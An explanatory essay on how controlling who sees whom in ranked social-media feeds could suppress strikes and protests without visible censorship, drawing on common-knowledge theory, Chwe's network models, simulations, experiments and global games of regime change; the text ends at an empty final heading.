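# How control over who sees whom can suppress collective action without visible censorship

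## What does a group need before it can act together, and what does a feed decide?

Collective action is action that works only if enough people take part, such as a protest, strike or boycott. For example, ten warehouse workers might all want to strike over pay. If eight or more walk out, the warehouse closes and the owner has to bargain. If fewer do, the owner sacks them and carries on. Each worker would strike if she expected at least seven others to join her. But none knows what the others think, so all ten report for work on Monday, and an outsider would conclude that they are content.

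Social scientists call this a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if enough others do. In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) distinguishes it from free-riding by motive. A free rider prefers to leave the effort to others whatever they do, like a herder who wants the common field green but still lets his animals overgraze it. Getting him to contribute requires changing his incentives, for example with a fine. The warehouse workers already want to strike if enough others will, but they lack a reason to believe that enough will. Hiding them from one another could therefore keep them at work, whereas pure free riders would stay at work however much they saw. Real movements probably contain both kinds of people. Many scholars have used "collective action problem" to mean only free-riding, while others argue that political protest is mostly a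 matter of coordination. Chwe adds that even penalizing free riders requires coordination first, since people usually join in punishing only if others do.

A person's threshold is the number of participants, counting herself, that she requires before she will take part. Each of the warehouse workers has a threshold of eight. Someone with a threshold of one will act alone, while someone with a threshold of eleven in a group of ten will never take part. In most crowds, thresholds vary. Chwe describes militants who will march with a handful of others, and moderates who wait until a large turnout makes marching seem reasonable.

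### What the ten workers would have to know

Suppose the canteen cook, who hears everything, takes each worker aside and tells her that all the others would strike if eight did. Their willingness is now mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone in the group knows it but may not know that the others know. This is not enough to start a strike. One of the workers, Rosa, now knows that her nine colleagues are willing, but she doesn't know that the cook has spoken to them too. As far as she knows, each of them may still feel alone and go to work, so she goes to work as well. If the cook adds that he has told the others, Rosa still doesn't know whether they know that he told her, so she has the same doubt one level up.

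Common knowledge would remove it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea its first full analysis in 1969, and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave it a rigorous mathematical form in 1976. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge* (2001, revised 2022), K(A) means "everyone in the group knows A", which is mutual knowledge. Common knowledge requires K(A), K(K(A)), K(K(K(A))) and every further step to be true.

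Lewis treated the endless list of beliefs about beliefs as a chain of implications that follows from a public event, provided each person can tell that everyone noticed the event and would draw the same conclusion from it. He did not suppose that anyone thinks through the whole list. People do seem to reason roughly as he described. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, gave participants short stories in which two characters learned of an event, such as a car crash, either in each other's presence or separately. When the characters had watched it together, participants were on average 88% confident that the characters knew of the event and 73% confident about beliefs nested six deep. Asked whether beliefs of any depth were justified, 63% said yes for the public event. But 23% said yes even when one character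 had learned of the event behind the other's back, so people sometimes see common knowledge where there is none.

Strict common knowledge is a very demanding standard, and a would-be striker can act on less. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". A fact is common p-belief when everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone holds that belief, and so on.

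Suppose two workers are each deciding whether to strike. Each gains 1 if both strike, loses 3 if she strikes alone, and gets 0 if she goes to work. If she thinks the other will strike with probability q, her expected gain from striking is q − 3(1 − q), or 4q − 3, which is positive only when q is above 0.75. Now suppose a notice calling for a strike goes up by the gate, and each worker independently has a 90% chance of reading it. If both have read it, each is 90% sure that both have, each is 90% sure that the other is 90% sure of this, and so on at every higher level. That both have read the notice is then common 0.9-belief. A worker who has read the notice has an expected gain of 0.6 from striking if the other also strikes whenever she has read it. If the chance of reading the notice were 70%, the same plan would have an expected loss of 0.2, and neither would follow it. *Approximating Common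 Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama 2015), a set of lecture slides on Monderer and Samet's work, proves the general result. When each person will act only if at least p sure that all the others will, the largest set of circumstances in which they can rationally act together is the set in which the favourable facts are common p-belief.

In the earlier example of ten workers, with the notice unchanged, a worker who has read it needs at least seven of the other nine to have read it too. If each of them has a 90% chance of having read it, she can be about 95% sure that enough have. At 70%, she can be only about 46% sure, so the strike is off even though most of the group still gets the message.

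Adding levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge does not provide this kind of confidence. The economist Ariel Rubinstein illustrated this with a puzzle, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two friends want to dine wherever their favourite chef is cooking, but only one of them learns which of two branches that is. Meeting at the riskier branch when he is there is worth 2 to each, going there alone means losing 4, and the other branch is safe. When he is at the riskier branch, the informed friend's computer e-mails the other's, and the computers keep confirming each other's messages until one is lost. The friends may reach seventeen levels of "she knows that I know". But whoever gets no further reply must think it slightly more likely than not that her own last message never arrived, and she needs to be two-thirds sure that her friend will come before the risk is worthwhile.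 Someone who has received no message plays safe, so someone with one message more does too, and so on for any number of messages. Rubinstein found this result hard to square with how people would behave. The philosopher Harvey Lederman's explanation is that real people do not take one another to be perfectly rational, which lets them coordinate after a few messages.

### The same words, sent privately or in public

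A public signal is information that everyone sees and knows the others see. Chwe illustrates this with the difference between copying people openly into an e-mail and blind-copying them. If a shop steward e-mails "strike on Thursday" to all ten workers, they read the same words either way, but only open copies show each worker who else received the message.

Rulers can exploit the difference between many people knowing something and each of them knowing that the others know it. In 1977 the Egyptian government tried to raise the price of bread, which it had held fixed for years, and major riots followed. Chwe reports that its tactics since then have included gradually shrinking the loaf and replacing some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each household could notice that its own loaf had changed but couldn't tell how many others had noticed, and there was no single moment for people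 to be angry together. Chwe thinks public ceremonies have the opposite effect. In his account, a royal procession matters less for its symbols than for its crowds, because each onlooker sees the others looking.

That is an interpretation of history, and it competes with other explanations of ritual, such as its emotional force. Experiments give the underlying claim firmer support. Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, found that more people attempted a risky joint venture after a loudspeaker broadcast than after messages that reached them privately or by messenger. Outside the laboratory, Chwe's 2015 article *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* describes a study by Eric Arias of a radio-style soap opera against domestic violence in a Mexican village. The soap opera had no measurable effect on the attitudes of villagers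 who heard it at home on a CD player, but it did have an effect when it was broadcast over the village loudspeaker or played at community meetings. Changing attitudes to violence is different from organizing a strike, but the study comes close to testing the theory because the content stayed the same while listeners' knowledge that others were hearing it varied.

### What a ranking system does

Most people now see each other's opinions partly through a feed, the stream of posts that a social media app displays. A ranking system is the software that picks and orders the posts, accounts or groups each user sees, including what engineers call recommender systems. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre on free speech, describes how these systems work, and their basic logic is much the same across the large platforms.

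The software first narrows everything it could show a user to a few hundred candidate posts. It then scores each one, mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the user will like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It bases this prediction mostly on how similar users responded to similar posts. Facebook's 2018 formula, as far as Narayanan could reconstruct it, multiplied the probability of each kind of response by a weight that staff chose, added up the results and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person posting. Finally, the system orders the posts by score, with corrections so that, for instance, one prolific friend does not fill the screen. Similar software suggests accounts to follow and groups to join, which affects whose posts are candidates next time.

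Following someone does not guarantee seeing their posts. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so the order of the feed largely determined what they saw. On TikTok's main page, following hardly matters, and the software chooses from everyone's posts.

Together, all the users' feeds form a visibility network, a map of whose posts the system shows to whom. Its links can run one way, so that Rosa sees a colleague who never sees her. A post's reach is the number of other users the system shows it to. Each user sees only her own feed, which makes a feed more like a blind-copied email than a loudspeaker announcement. Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) complain in *Prosocial Media* that people receive posts because of the communities the software has inferred they belong to, without a clear view of who else in those communities is seeing the posts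 and agreeing.

Chwe took nearly the opposite view in a 2015 article, calling Facebook and Twitter prime generators of common knowledge. The disagreement is probably due partly to timing. Until 2016, Twitter mostly showed people what the accounts they followed had posted or retweeted, so a user could guess fairly well what a fellow follower had seen. But Facebook was already ranking posts by then, and even a personalised feed carries some public signals, such as like counts. How much common knowledge a feed creates depends on its design, which the operator can change.

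### Ways to limit a voice

Whoever runs a platform, or the network underneath it, has many ways to keep people from hearing someone, and some are much easier for the people affected to notice than others.

| Measure | What the operator does | What those affected can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown or block | Cuts off a region or a whole site | Everyone notices at once |
| Ban | Closes an account | The owner is locked out, and followers find the account gone |
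| Deletion | Removes a post | A gap where the post was |
| Exclusion from recommendations | Keeps a post, account or group out of the pool of candidates | Followers may still see it; strangers never come across it |
| Downranking | Places a post lower in feeds without removing it | Fewer responses, as on any slow day |
| Withheld introduction | Never suggests that two people, or a person and a group, connect | Usually nothing, since neither knows what is missing |

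The upper rows are visible censorship, which those affected can notice. The lower rows are ordinary practice on large platforms. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) documents how Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, TikTok, Reddit and others came to use what Gillespie calls reduction, which means leaving a post up while limiting how far it travels. A platform can recommend something less, not recommend it at all, or withhold it only from some users, for example by age or region. The declared targets are misinformation, clickbait and material that comes close to breaking the rules. YouTube said that its 2019 policy cut the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to by 70% on average. Outsiders could hardly check this figure, since YouTube itself decided which videos belonged in the category. Gillespie argues that reduction is content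 moderation just as deletion is, and should face the same scrutiny. He also reports a less noble motive for it, based on informal conversations with a dozen or more platform employees. Reducing a post is politically safer than removing it because it draws fewer accusations of censorship.

Reduced reach is hard to detect, mainly because it leaves no mark as a deletion does and there is no "normal" reach to compare it with. Reach also varies widely without any intervention. On TikTok, an account's most popular video gets on average 64 times the views of its median one, so a bad week doesn't prove suppression, and users who suspect a hidden penalty are sometimes wrong. Small interventions can still have large effects. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's simplified simulation, cutting the chance that each user sees a post by 10% barely matters, but a 20% cut shrinks the post's reach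 tenfold because it no longer passes from one circle of acquaintances to the next. The exact numbers apply only to that simulated network, but real networks could show a similar sudden shift from harmless to drastic effects.

Everything in the lower half of the table resembles the shrinking loaf. The warehouse workers could all keep their accounts, post freely and read posts every day, and still never learn that there are ten of them. The claim that such limits can stop people from taking an action they want to take is stronger than the claim that platforms influence opinion, because the workers' opinions never change. It requires that people were willing to act, that they depended on the feed to find out that others were willing, and that they did not find out elsewhere, such as at a union meeting or over lunch. Chwe's model of networks and thresholds shows how this could happen in principle,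 but whether anyone has done it to a real movement is disputed.

The effect can also arise without anyone intending it. A post asking "who else would walk out on Thursday?" might collect few likes, because colleagues hesitate to react where a manager could be looking. Software that ranks by predicted engagement would then show it to fewer people, and it would collect even fewer likes. Operators also misjudge their own systems. Facebook's 2018 change was meant to prioritise posts from friends and family, but by 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the company announced tests of showing less political content. A rule that broad also limits the reach of strike calls, whether or not anyone at the company has a view about strikes.

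## How can a group be stopped by changing who sees whom when nobody is silenced?

Moving one link in a network of four people can be enough to stop them from acting together. This can be demonstrated with the model that Chwe (1999) set out in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*. Each person either acts or stays at home. A person who acts gets 1 if the number of people acting, including her, reaches her threshold, and loses z if it falls short. A person who stays at home gets 0 even when the others succeed, so nobody in the model gains by free-riding.

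If a link runs from Ben to Ana, she knows his threshold, and so how willing he is to act. She also knows which of the people she hears from hear from one another. Chwe assumes that people act only when they are certain that enough others will, which amounts to making z very large. He also assumes that when more than one outcome would be stable, the one with the most participants occurs. This second assumption favours the group, so when nobody acts in the model, the reason is what people know.

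### Four workers and one moved link

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan work on a production line that any three of them could halt, and each has a threshold of three. Two-way links join Ana to Ben, Ben to Cleo, Cleo to Dan and Dan to Ana, forming a square. Each worker hears from two colleagues but not the one opposite.

Ana knows that Ben and Dan would each strike in a group of three. With her, that makes three, so she knows there are enough willing people. The other three workers know the same about their own neighbours, but all four go to work.

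Ana doesn't hear from Cleo. For all she knows, Cleo has a threshold of five and would never strike in a group of four. Ben, who does hear from Cleo, would then know of only one willing colleague, Ana. He would need Dan as well, and he knows nothing about Dan, so he would go to work. Since Ana can't rule this out, she can't count on Ben, and the same reasoning applies to Dan. Everyone else in the square is in the same position.

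If one link moves, so that Cleo hears from Ana instead of Dan, the network becomes what Chwe calls a kite, a triangle with a tail.

| Worker | Hears from, in the square | Strikes? | Hears from, in the kite | Strikes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Dan | No | Ben, Cleo, Dan | Yes |
| Ben | Ana, Cleo | No | Ana, Cleo | Yes |
| Cleo | Ben, Dan | No | Ana, Ben | Yes |
| Dan | Ana, Cleo | No | Ana | No |

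Ana, Ben and Cleo all hear from one another, and each knows that the other two hear from each other. They now have common knowledge that each is willing to strike in a group of three, so they strike. Dan hears only from Ana and can't tell whether enough others will strike with her, so he goes to work.

Ben hears from the same two people in both cases, and their thresholds don't change, but he strikes only in the kite, where those two people are linked to each other.

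A platform operator who wanted to prevent the strike could reverse the move by hiding Ana and Cleo from each other and introducing Cleo to Dan. All four could still post whatever they liked. Ben and Cleo would each still have two readers, Dan would go from one reader to two, and only Ana would lose a reader.

However, rewiring the group into a square might only delay the strike. Chwe also lets information travel one link further in each period, so people learn the thresholds of their contacts' contacts. Everyone in the square is within two links of everyone else, so all four strike in the second period. To prevent this, an operator would also have to keep people from passing on what they learn. A delay may be enough, though, if the strike only makes sense on a particular day.

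### Cliques and stages

Ana, Ben and Cleo form a clique, a set of people who all hear from one another. When everyone has the same threshold and information travels only one link, people act only if they belong to a clique at least as large as that threshold. This condition is very demanding. The ten warehouse workers have a threshold of eight, and if all ten hear from one another, there are 45 links and the strike goes ahead. If three links are cut, so that three separate pairs of workers no longer hear from each other, no clique of eight remains, because any group of eight leaves out only two people and so includes both members of at least one of those pairs. In the model nobody strikes, although each worker still hears from at least eight of her nine colleagues.

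When thresholds vary, a group can act without everyone being linked to everyone else. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) identifies the smallest networks that let everyone act. These networks sort people into stages, from initial adopters through followers to late adopters. The links serve only to inform each stage about the earlier ones and to create common knowledge within each stage.

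Imagine two militants who will each march if at least two people march, counting themselves, and two moderates who will each march only if all four do. The militants hear from each other, and the moderates hear from both militants and from each other, so all four march. If the moderates stop hearing from each other, each can count on only three marchers, including herself, and both stay home. The militants march alone, and a passer-by would conclude that they have little support.

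Two-way communication makes collective action harder to stop. In simpler cascade models, such as the sociologist Mark Granovetter's, nobody acts unless someone is willing to go first, so a slight rise in the lowest thresholds can prevent any action. Chwe found that this fragility depends heavily on the assumption that communication never runs both ways. Two people with a threshold of two, meaning each will act if the other does, can start together if they hear from each other.

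He also simulated thirty people with different patterns of contact. Close-knit links, where a person's contacts also know one another, worked better when thresholds were low and a small group was enough to act. Links scattered across the population worked better when thresholds were high, because a large group needs news from far away. So an operator who scattered everyone's contacts might prevent a walkout by a dozen people but make a mass demonstration easier.

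### When people cannot see the wider network

In Chwe's model, people know which of their contacts hear from one another. Users of a ranked feed can sometimes see who follows whom, but not which posts the software delivered. *Collective Action Through Common Knowledge Using A Facebook Model* (Korkmaz, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2014) models people who know only the part of the network near them. It keeps Chwe's payoffs of 0, 1 and −z, but people write their willingness on their friends' walls, the profile pages where a user's friends could post and read one another's posts. People therefore learn about their friends and their friends' friends. The model has no ranking, so every friend sees every post.

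Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and a fifth colleague, Eve, are friends in a ring, in that order, and each has a threshold of four. Ana reads about Ben and Eve on her own wall, about Cleo on Ben's wall and about Dan on Eve's. She knows that all five are willing, and so does everyone else. But Ana can't see whether Cleo and Dan are friends. If they aren't, and have no other friends, Cleo knows only about herself, Ben and Ana, so she will stay at home. Dan would be in the same position. Ana can't rule this out, so she stays at home, and so do the rest. If the whole network were common knowledge, all five would act.

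If a friendship between Ana and Dan replaces the one between Ana and Eve, the pentagon becomes a square with Eve attached to Dan. Ana, Cleo and Eve now all write on Dan's wall, and each knows that the others can read it, so these four have common knowledge of one another's willingness. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan have it too. Everyone belongs to a group of four, so everyone acts, even though the five people know less about one another's willingness than they did in the pentagon, because Ben and Eve are now too far apart to know anything about each other.

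Korkmaz and colleagues proved that a group can have common knowledge of its members' willingness to act only if the friendships among them include a complete bipartite network. In such a network, the group divides into two sides and each person on one side is friends with everyone on the other. The extreme case is a star, with one person on one side and everyone else on the other, all reading the same wall. A star can be of any size and needs few links. Ten workers need 45 friendships to form a clique but only nine to form a star around a shop steward. But the star relies on everyone reading the same wall, so an operator who showed each reader a different selection of posts from the steward's wall could undo the common knowledge of all ten at once.

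People in this model also learn from what others do. If someone with a threshold of four has acted, at least four people must be acting, because she would otherwise have stayed out. Suppose everyone's threshold is one more than the best-connected person's number of friends. That person and her friends are then exactly enough to start. Their other friends see someone with the same threshold as theirs act, infer that enough people are taking part, and join, so action spreads through the whole connected network. Hiding people's actions would stop this spread, even if their earlier statements of willingness remained visible.

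Simulations then ran the model on a map of real friendships among 43,953 Facebook users, who had about eight friends each. Every user had a threshold of nine. When all users were active in every period, about 80% acted in the first one, because the map contained more than 250,000 overlapping complete bipartite groups. When each user had only a 5% chance of being active in a given period, an average of 28% had acted by period 20, compared with 60% under Chwe's rule, which lets news travel further each period. At 1%, nobody acted in the first 30 periods. The starting time could vary a hundredfold between runs, but once action had begun, it spread fast.

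In a further test, half the users had thresholds too high for them to start anything. As the researchers raised the other half's threshold, action fell sharply from widespread to very little, and the fall came at a lower threshold when users were active less often.

These simulations used real friendships but assumed how people would behave. They suggest that a ranking system that delivered statements of willingness only now and then might have much the same effect as users who are seldom online. Near a tipping point, a small reduction in how often those statements were delivered could matter a great deal. The simulations also suggest that moving a single link would achieve nothing in a network with so many overlapping groups.

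### Can the theory survive without infinite knowledge?

Common p-belief can help explain strikes even though nobody can hold an endless list of beliefs about beliefs. It lowers the certainty required at every level of the list instead of removing the higher levels, which Rubinstein's e-mail game showed doesn't help. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2020) explain in *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* that Monderer and Samet showed the endless list is equivalent to an event that cannot happen without everyone believing, with probability at least p, that it has happened. A canteen meeting attended by all ten workers is such an event, so nobody there has to work through any levels.

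People in Chwe's cliques don't need infinite reasoning either. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (Liddell and DeDeo, 2015) describes an "egoist", who assumes that everyone she meets knows what she knows. She acts as soon as she hears from enough willing people. A more careful person can follow Chwe's rule by asking only how many of her contacts would be certain to act if they were all egoists. In the square, Ana can't be certain that any of her contacts would act, because she doesn't know what Ben hears from Cleo.

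Four egoists in the square would all strike, and they would succeed. Rewiring therefore stops only people cautious enough to worry about what others know. In other networks, however, egoists are hurt by their confidence. If Ben and Cleo both heard from Ana but not from each other, and nobody else was involved, an egoist Ana would strike alone.

The example of the ten workers shows another weakness in Chwe's model. Cutting three of their 45 links ends the strike in the model, but real workers who heard from eight willing colleagues would surely walk out. If each worker thinks there is a 90% chance that the colleague she can't hear from is willing, and needs to be only 75% sure of success, the strike can go ahead. Burrell and Schoenebeck make a similar criticism for large populations. If any two people have a 50% chance of hearing from each other, everyone hears from about half the population,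 yet large cliques are unlikely.

A fact is a factional belief when at least a given fraction of the population believes it with probability at least p, at least that fraction believes with probability at least p that the first condition holds, and so on. The rest of the population can be ignorant or hostile.

In the worked example, people stand on a large grid and each hears from four neighbours. The country is equally likely to be in an angry mood, in which 80% of people are willing to revolt, or a loyal one, in which 20% are. A willing person wants at least half the population to revolt with her and will act if she is at least 40% sure that it will. She treats herself and her neighbours as a sample of five. If two neighbours are willing, she puts the chance of an angry mood at 80%, and if only one is willing, at 20%.

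In an angry country, about 78% of people are willing and have at least two willing neighbours. Each of them can work out that there is a more than 40% chance that at least half the population is in the same position. A revolt by half the country is therefore a stable outcome, although no three people on the grid all hear from one another. Such games have other stable outcomes, and Burrell and Schoenebeck don't predict which one would occur.

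Their method calculates the largest revolt that a big population could sustain from only the number of contacts each person has. Who those contacts are makes almost no difference, so it would be pointless for an operator to trade one link for another, as in the square and the kite. Reducing people's contacts might even backfire. If a willing person has a single contact, her own anger is half of her evidence. Even if that contact is unwilling, she thinks an angry mood is 50% likely, which is enough for her to join if she needs only 40%.

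All of this assumes that willing people are scattered at random, so that each person's contacts are a fair sample of the country. If a ranking system selected contacts by their opinions, the sample would be biased, and people who still treated their feeds as a fair sample would misjudge how many others are willing.

In a newer approach, people learn what others know from experience instead of reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) simulates 500 people who meet in pairs. One offers a piece of information, such as a new slang phrase, and the other accepts or rejects it depending on how sure she is that people generally know it. Each then adjusts her estimate of what others know, and people share common ground when their estimates match. In the simulated offline conversations, 10% of responses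 fail to reach the sender, who takes silence as rejection. In the online ones, 50% fail to reach the sender, who takes silence as neutral. With sixteen competing pieces of information, the offline population split on average into two groups with separate common ground, and the online population into about twelve.

A platform that hid replies wouldn't always divide people. In the simulation, when senders took silence as rejection, losing more replies made a single common ground more likely, because people dropped most of the alternatives. When senders took silence as acceptance and had many alternatives, common ground collapsed completely. The online and offline settings were assumed rather than measured, and the simulated people share information without having to risk anything on it.

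### What people did in experiments

Laboratory evidence, such as the loudspeaker experiments by Thomas and colleagues described in the previous section, supports the distinction between common and shared knowledge. However, those experiments involved imagined choices by pairs of people, with no network.

In six experiments by Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013), however, groups with two levels of knowledge sometimes coordinated more often than groups with common knowledge.

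Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues (2018), in *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks*, tested Chwe's model more directly, with 165 people recruited online. Each person made a series of decisions in a group of five, not knowing that the other four members were computer programs that followed the theory. Staying out paid 50 units. Taking part paid 150 if enough others did and nothing if they didn't. The researchers set the threshold at either one or three other participants, which makes two or four including the person herself. They varied the shape of the network, whether people could see all of it or only their own links, and whether members could send their contacts a ready-made message stating whether they would take part.

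In the most revealing case, each person had a threshold of two and was linked to all four others, who were played by programs and each had a threshold of four. The person couldn't see whether the others were linked to one another. In theory nobody should take part, because none of the four could be sure of the rest. Without messages, 86% of people took part anyway. When messages were allowed, the programs truthfully announced that they would stay out, and participation fell to 18%.

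Ignorance alone, then, did not suppress action in this experiment, but learning that others would stay out did. People with a threshold of four gave similar evidence. Without messages, between 59% and 79% of them took part when they could see only their own links, and between 61% and 79% did when they could see that everyone was linked to everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, although the theory predicts that none should take part in the first case and all should in the second.

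This casts doubt on the idea that hiding willing people from one another is enough to stop them. If people tend to assume the best about those they can't see, an operator would do better to show them colleagues who are staying at home. Messages also increased participation when the news was good. Among people with a threshold of two who could see all of a fully connected network, participation rose from 79–95% to 98–100%.

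Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the surprising 86% to unrealistic optimism, but the payoffs may explain much of it. Taking part was worthwhile for anyone who thought the chance of success was more than one-third. A person who needed only one of four others to join her would reach that figure if she thought each was 10% likely to take part. She risked only 50 units ($1.50). Chwe's model describes people who won't act unless they are certain of success, and someone facing dismissal or prison is closer to that than a paid volunteer in an online game. The experiment doesn't show how optimistic people would be with more at stake.

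The researchers also fed the observed behaviour into simulations of a high-school contact network and a friendship network. In the experiment, people with the higher threshold often held back even when they should have acted according to the theory, and in one condition only 64% took part. This hardly mattered in the simulations, because many people belonged to several cliques and had a chance to join through each one. If each clique gives an independent 64% chance, a member of two has an 87% chance of acting and a member of three about 95%. About half the people in the friendship network belonged to at least two cliques, as did almost everyone in the high school. To stop such a person from joining by rewiring the network, an operator would have to break up every clique large enough to prompt her to act.

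## Does losing a shared public signal always protect those in power?

In the model economists most often use for this question, a game of regime change, losing a shared signal protects strong regimes and can bring down weak ones. Members of a large population decide simultaneously whether to attack a regime, which could be a government, a currency peg or the warehouse owner. The regime has a strength θ and falls if the share of people attacking reaches θ, so a regime with θ = 0.3 falls if 30% attack. A regime with θ at or below zero falls even if nobody attacks, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does.

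An attacker gains 1 − t if the regime falls and loses t if it survives, where t is between 0 and 1. Staying at home yields 0, so attacking is worthwhile when she thinks the chance of success is at least t. Unlike in Chwe's model, where people were unsure whether others were willing to take part, everyone here has the same motives and knows that the others do too, but they may not know exactly how many people it would take to bring down the regime.

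### Where the line between falling and surviving lies

Suppose first that θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1. Two outcomes are then stable. Either everyone attacks and the regime falls, or nobody attacks and it survives. The outcome depends on what people expect each other to do, and the model doesn't predict which will happen.

Suppose each person has only a private estimate of θ, slightly too high or too low. Economists call this a global game, and it has a single outcome. With t = 0.5, for example, someone whose estimate is well below zero attacks whatever the others do, because she expects the regime to collapse anyway. Someone with an estimate just above zero knows that a small turnout would be enough and that many people probably have estimates below zero, so she attacks too. That makes attacking worthwhile for people with slightly higher estimates, and the reasoning continues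 upwards. Similar reasoning works downwards from the top. People with estimates well above 1 stay at home, so people just below 1, who would need nearly everyone to attack, stay at home as well. The two chains of reasoning meet at a cut-off strength.

The cut-off can be found from the person whose estimate of the regime's strength leaves her undecided about attacking. Only people with lower estimates attack. She doesn't know how her estimate ranks among everyone's, so she thinks every turnout from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A regime at the cut-off, θ*, faces a turnout of θ*, and weaker regimes face larger ones. The regime therefore falls if turnout is at least θ*, and she puts the chance of that at 1 − θ*. Since she is undecided, this chance must equal t, so the cut-off is 1 − t.

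With t = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.5, and two regimes on either side of it fare very differently.

| What people know | Regime with θ = 0.3 | Regime with θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| θ is common knowledge | Could fall or survive | Could fall or survive |
| Each has a slightly inaccurate private estimate | Falls | Survives |
| They also share a precise public signal | Could fall or survive | Could fall or survive |

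When private estimates are very accurate, almost everyone facing the stronger regime knows that a 70% turnout would bring it down. Everyone would gain from such a turnout, yet they all stay at home. This is mutual knowledge without common knowledge, as in Rubinstein's e-mail puzzle. The weaker regime loses the protection it might have had if everyone had confidently expected nobody to protest.

The position of the cut-off depends on what people stand to win and lose. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) turn the game into a statistical model of coups, in which participants gain b if a coup succeeds and lose k if it fails. Taking part is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least t = k/(b + k). The two workers in an earlier example stood to gain 1 or lose 3, so their t would be 0.75 and only regimes weaker than 0.25 would fall. If failure means prison,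 and that loss is nine times the gain from success, the cut-off drops to 0.1. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, t is 0.2 and every regime weaker than 0.8 falls. So a government that jails protesters has much more to gain from the loss of shared signals than an employer who can only dock a day's pay.

Baker and colleagues note that laboratory tests have given the theory only limited support, and that models in which people reason just a few steps ahead often fit people's behaviour better. If they stop early, the two chains of reasoning may never meet. A regime of 0.7 would then be less safe than the table suggests, and one of 0.3 less certain to fall.

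### How precise a public signal has to be

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) shows that the game has a single outcome, whatever the shared information indicates, if and only if β ≥ α²/(2π), where β is the precision of each private estimate and α is the precision of everything people know in common, including public news. Precision is one divided by the square of an estimate's typical error (its standard deviation), so an estimate that is usually off by about 0.1 has a precision of 100.

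The typical error in private estimates must be no more than about 2.5 times the square of the typical error in the shared information. If the shared error is 0.2, the private error must be 0.1 or less. If the shared error halves to 0.1, the private error must be 0.025 or less.

Suppose that both errors are 0.1, t is 0.5, and the news correctly reports the regime's strength as 0.7. The condition then fails, and in one stable outcome almost everyone attacks and the regime falls, while in another almost nobody attacks. Without the news, the regime would have been safe.

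A public signal can also make a large difference when only one outcome is possible. With t still at 0.5, the private error still at 0.1 and the shared error at 0.2, the cut-off stays at 0.5 if the shared information points to a strength of 0.5. It drops to about 0.11 if the shared information points to 0.6, and rises to about 0.89 if it points to 0.4. The shared estimate has this much effect, even though the private ones are four times as precise, because each person knows that it is affecting everybody else's decision too.

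A regime whose true strength is 0.3 but looks like 0.6 on state television would therefore survive, though it would fall if people had only their private estimates. Its rulers benefit from a shared signal, much as Chwe's kings benefited from processions, and a technology that scattered the television audience would endanger them.

The idea that public news can make revolt possible again depends partly on the details of the model. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, drops the assumption that people start from the same beliefs. When their starting beliefs differ substantially, the game has a single outcome. Kuhle also shows that a sufficiently precise public signal can produce a single outcome instead of several.

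### The argument that feeds do the censor's work

Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, uses the regime-change game as part of a wider explanation of why capitalism has lasted. City squares, single-channel broadcasting and the Friday prayer networks of Iran's 1978–79 revolution all gave people public signals, whereas a personalised feed gives each user her own selection. Ova assumes that a society informed by such feeds has no public signal of how discontented people are overall. This puts it in the private-estimate version of the game without any censorship, and people could share a grievance indefinitely without acting on it together.

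Ova overstates the result. He writes that the whole middle range, in which revolt was possible under full information, "goes quiet", and that people attack only when conditions are extreme. But his diagram uses t = 0.5, where every regime weaker than 0.5 falls. For half of the range, losing public signals turns a possible revolt into a certain one. His description fits only if t is close to 1, meaning people won't act unless they are almost sure of success.

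Studies have found that social media increased protest in Russia, but Ova replies that they measured connectivity, while his claim is about curation. Market prices may also be a problem for his argument, because everyone can see a crash. Angeletos and Werning's *Crises and Prices* (2006) shows that a price which pools people's private information acts as a public signal, and that this guarantees more than one possible outcome when private errors are small. Ova accepts that crashes have rallied crowds but argues that governments now respond faster than crowds do. The United States took 816 days to guarantee deposits across the system in the banking crisis of the early 1930s, 18 days to take the equivalent step in 2008, and two in 2023. These examples cover only banking panics, and don't show that governments respond as quickly to a sudden rise in rents or a rigged election.

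The protests of 2019–24 in Hong Kong, Chile, Lebanon, Iraq, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh look like counterexamples, since huge numbers of people with personalised feeds found one another. Ova replies that physical squares briefly restored the public signal. He counts a change of regime only in Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, where he judges that the state could no longer buy off discontent. There are few cases, and he scored them after the events. His reply also weakens his account, because feeds don't keep people in the private-estimate game for long if they can restore the public signal by walking to a square.

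The most serious objection, in his view, is that his version of the game lets people act only once. In reality they can try again, and he concedes that the theory then no longer determines the direction of the effect.

### What people learn from a failed attempt

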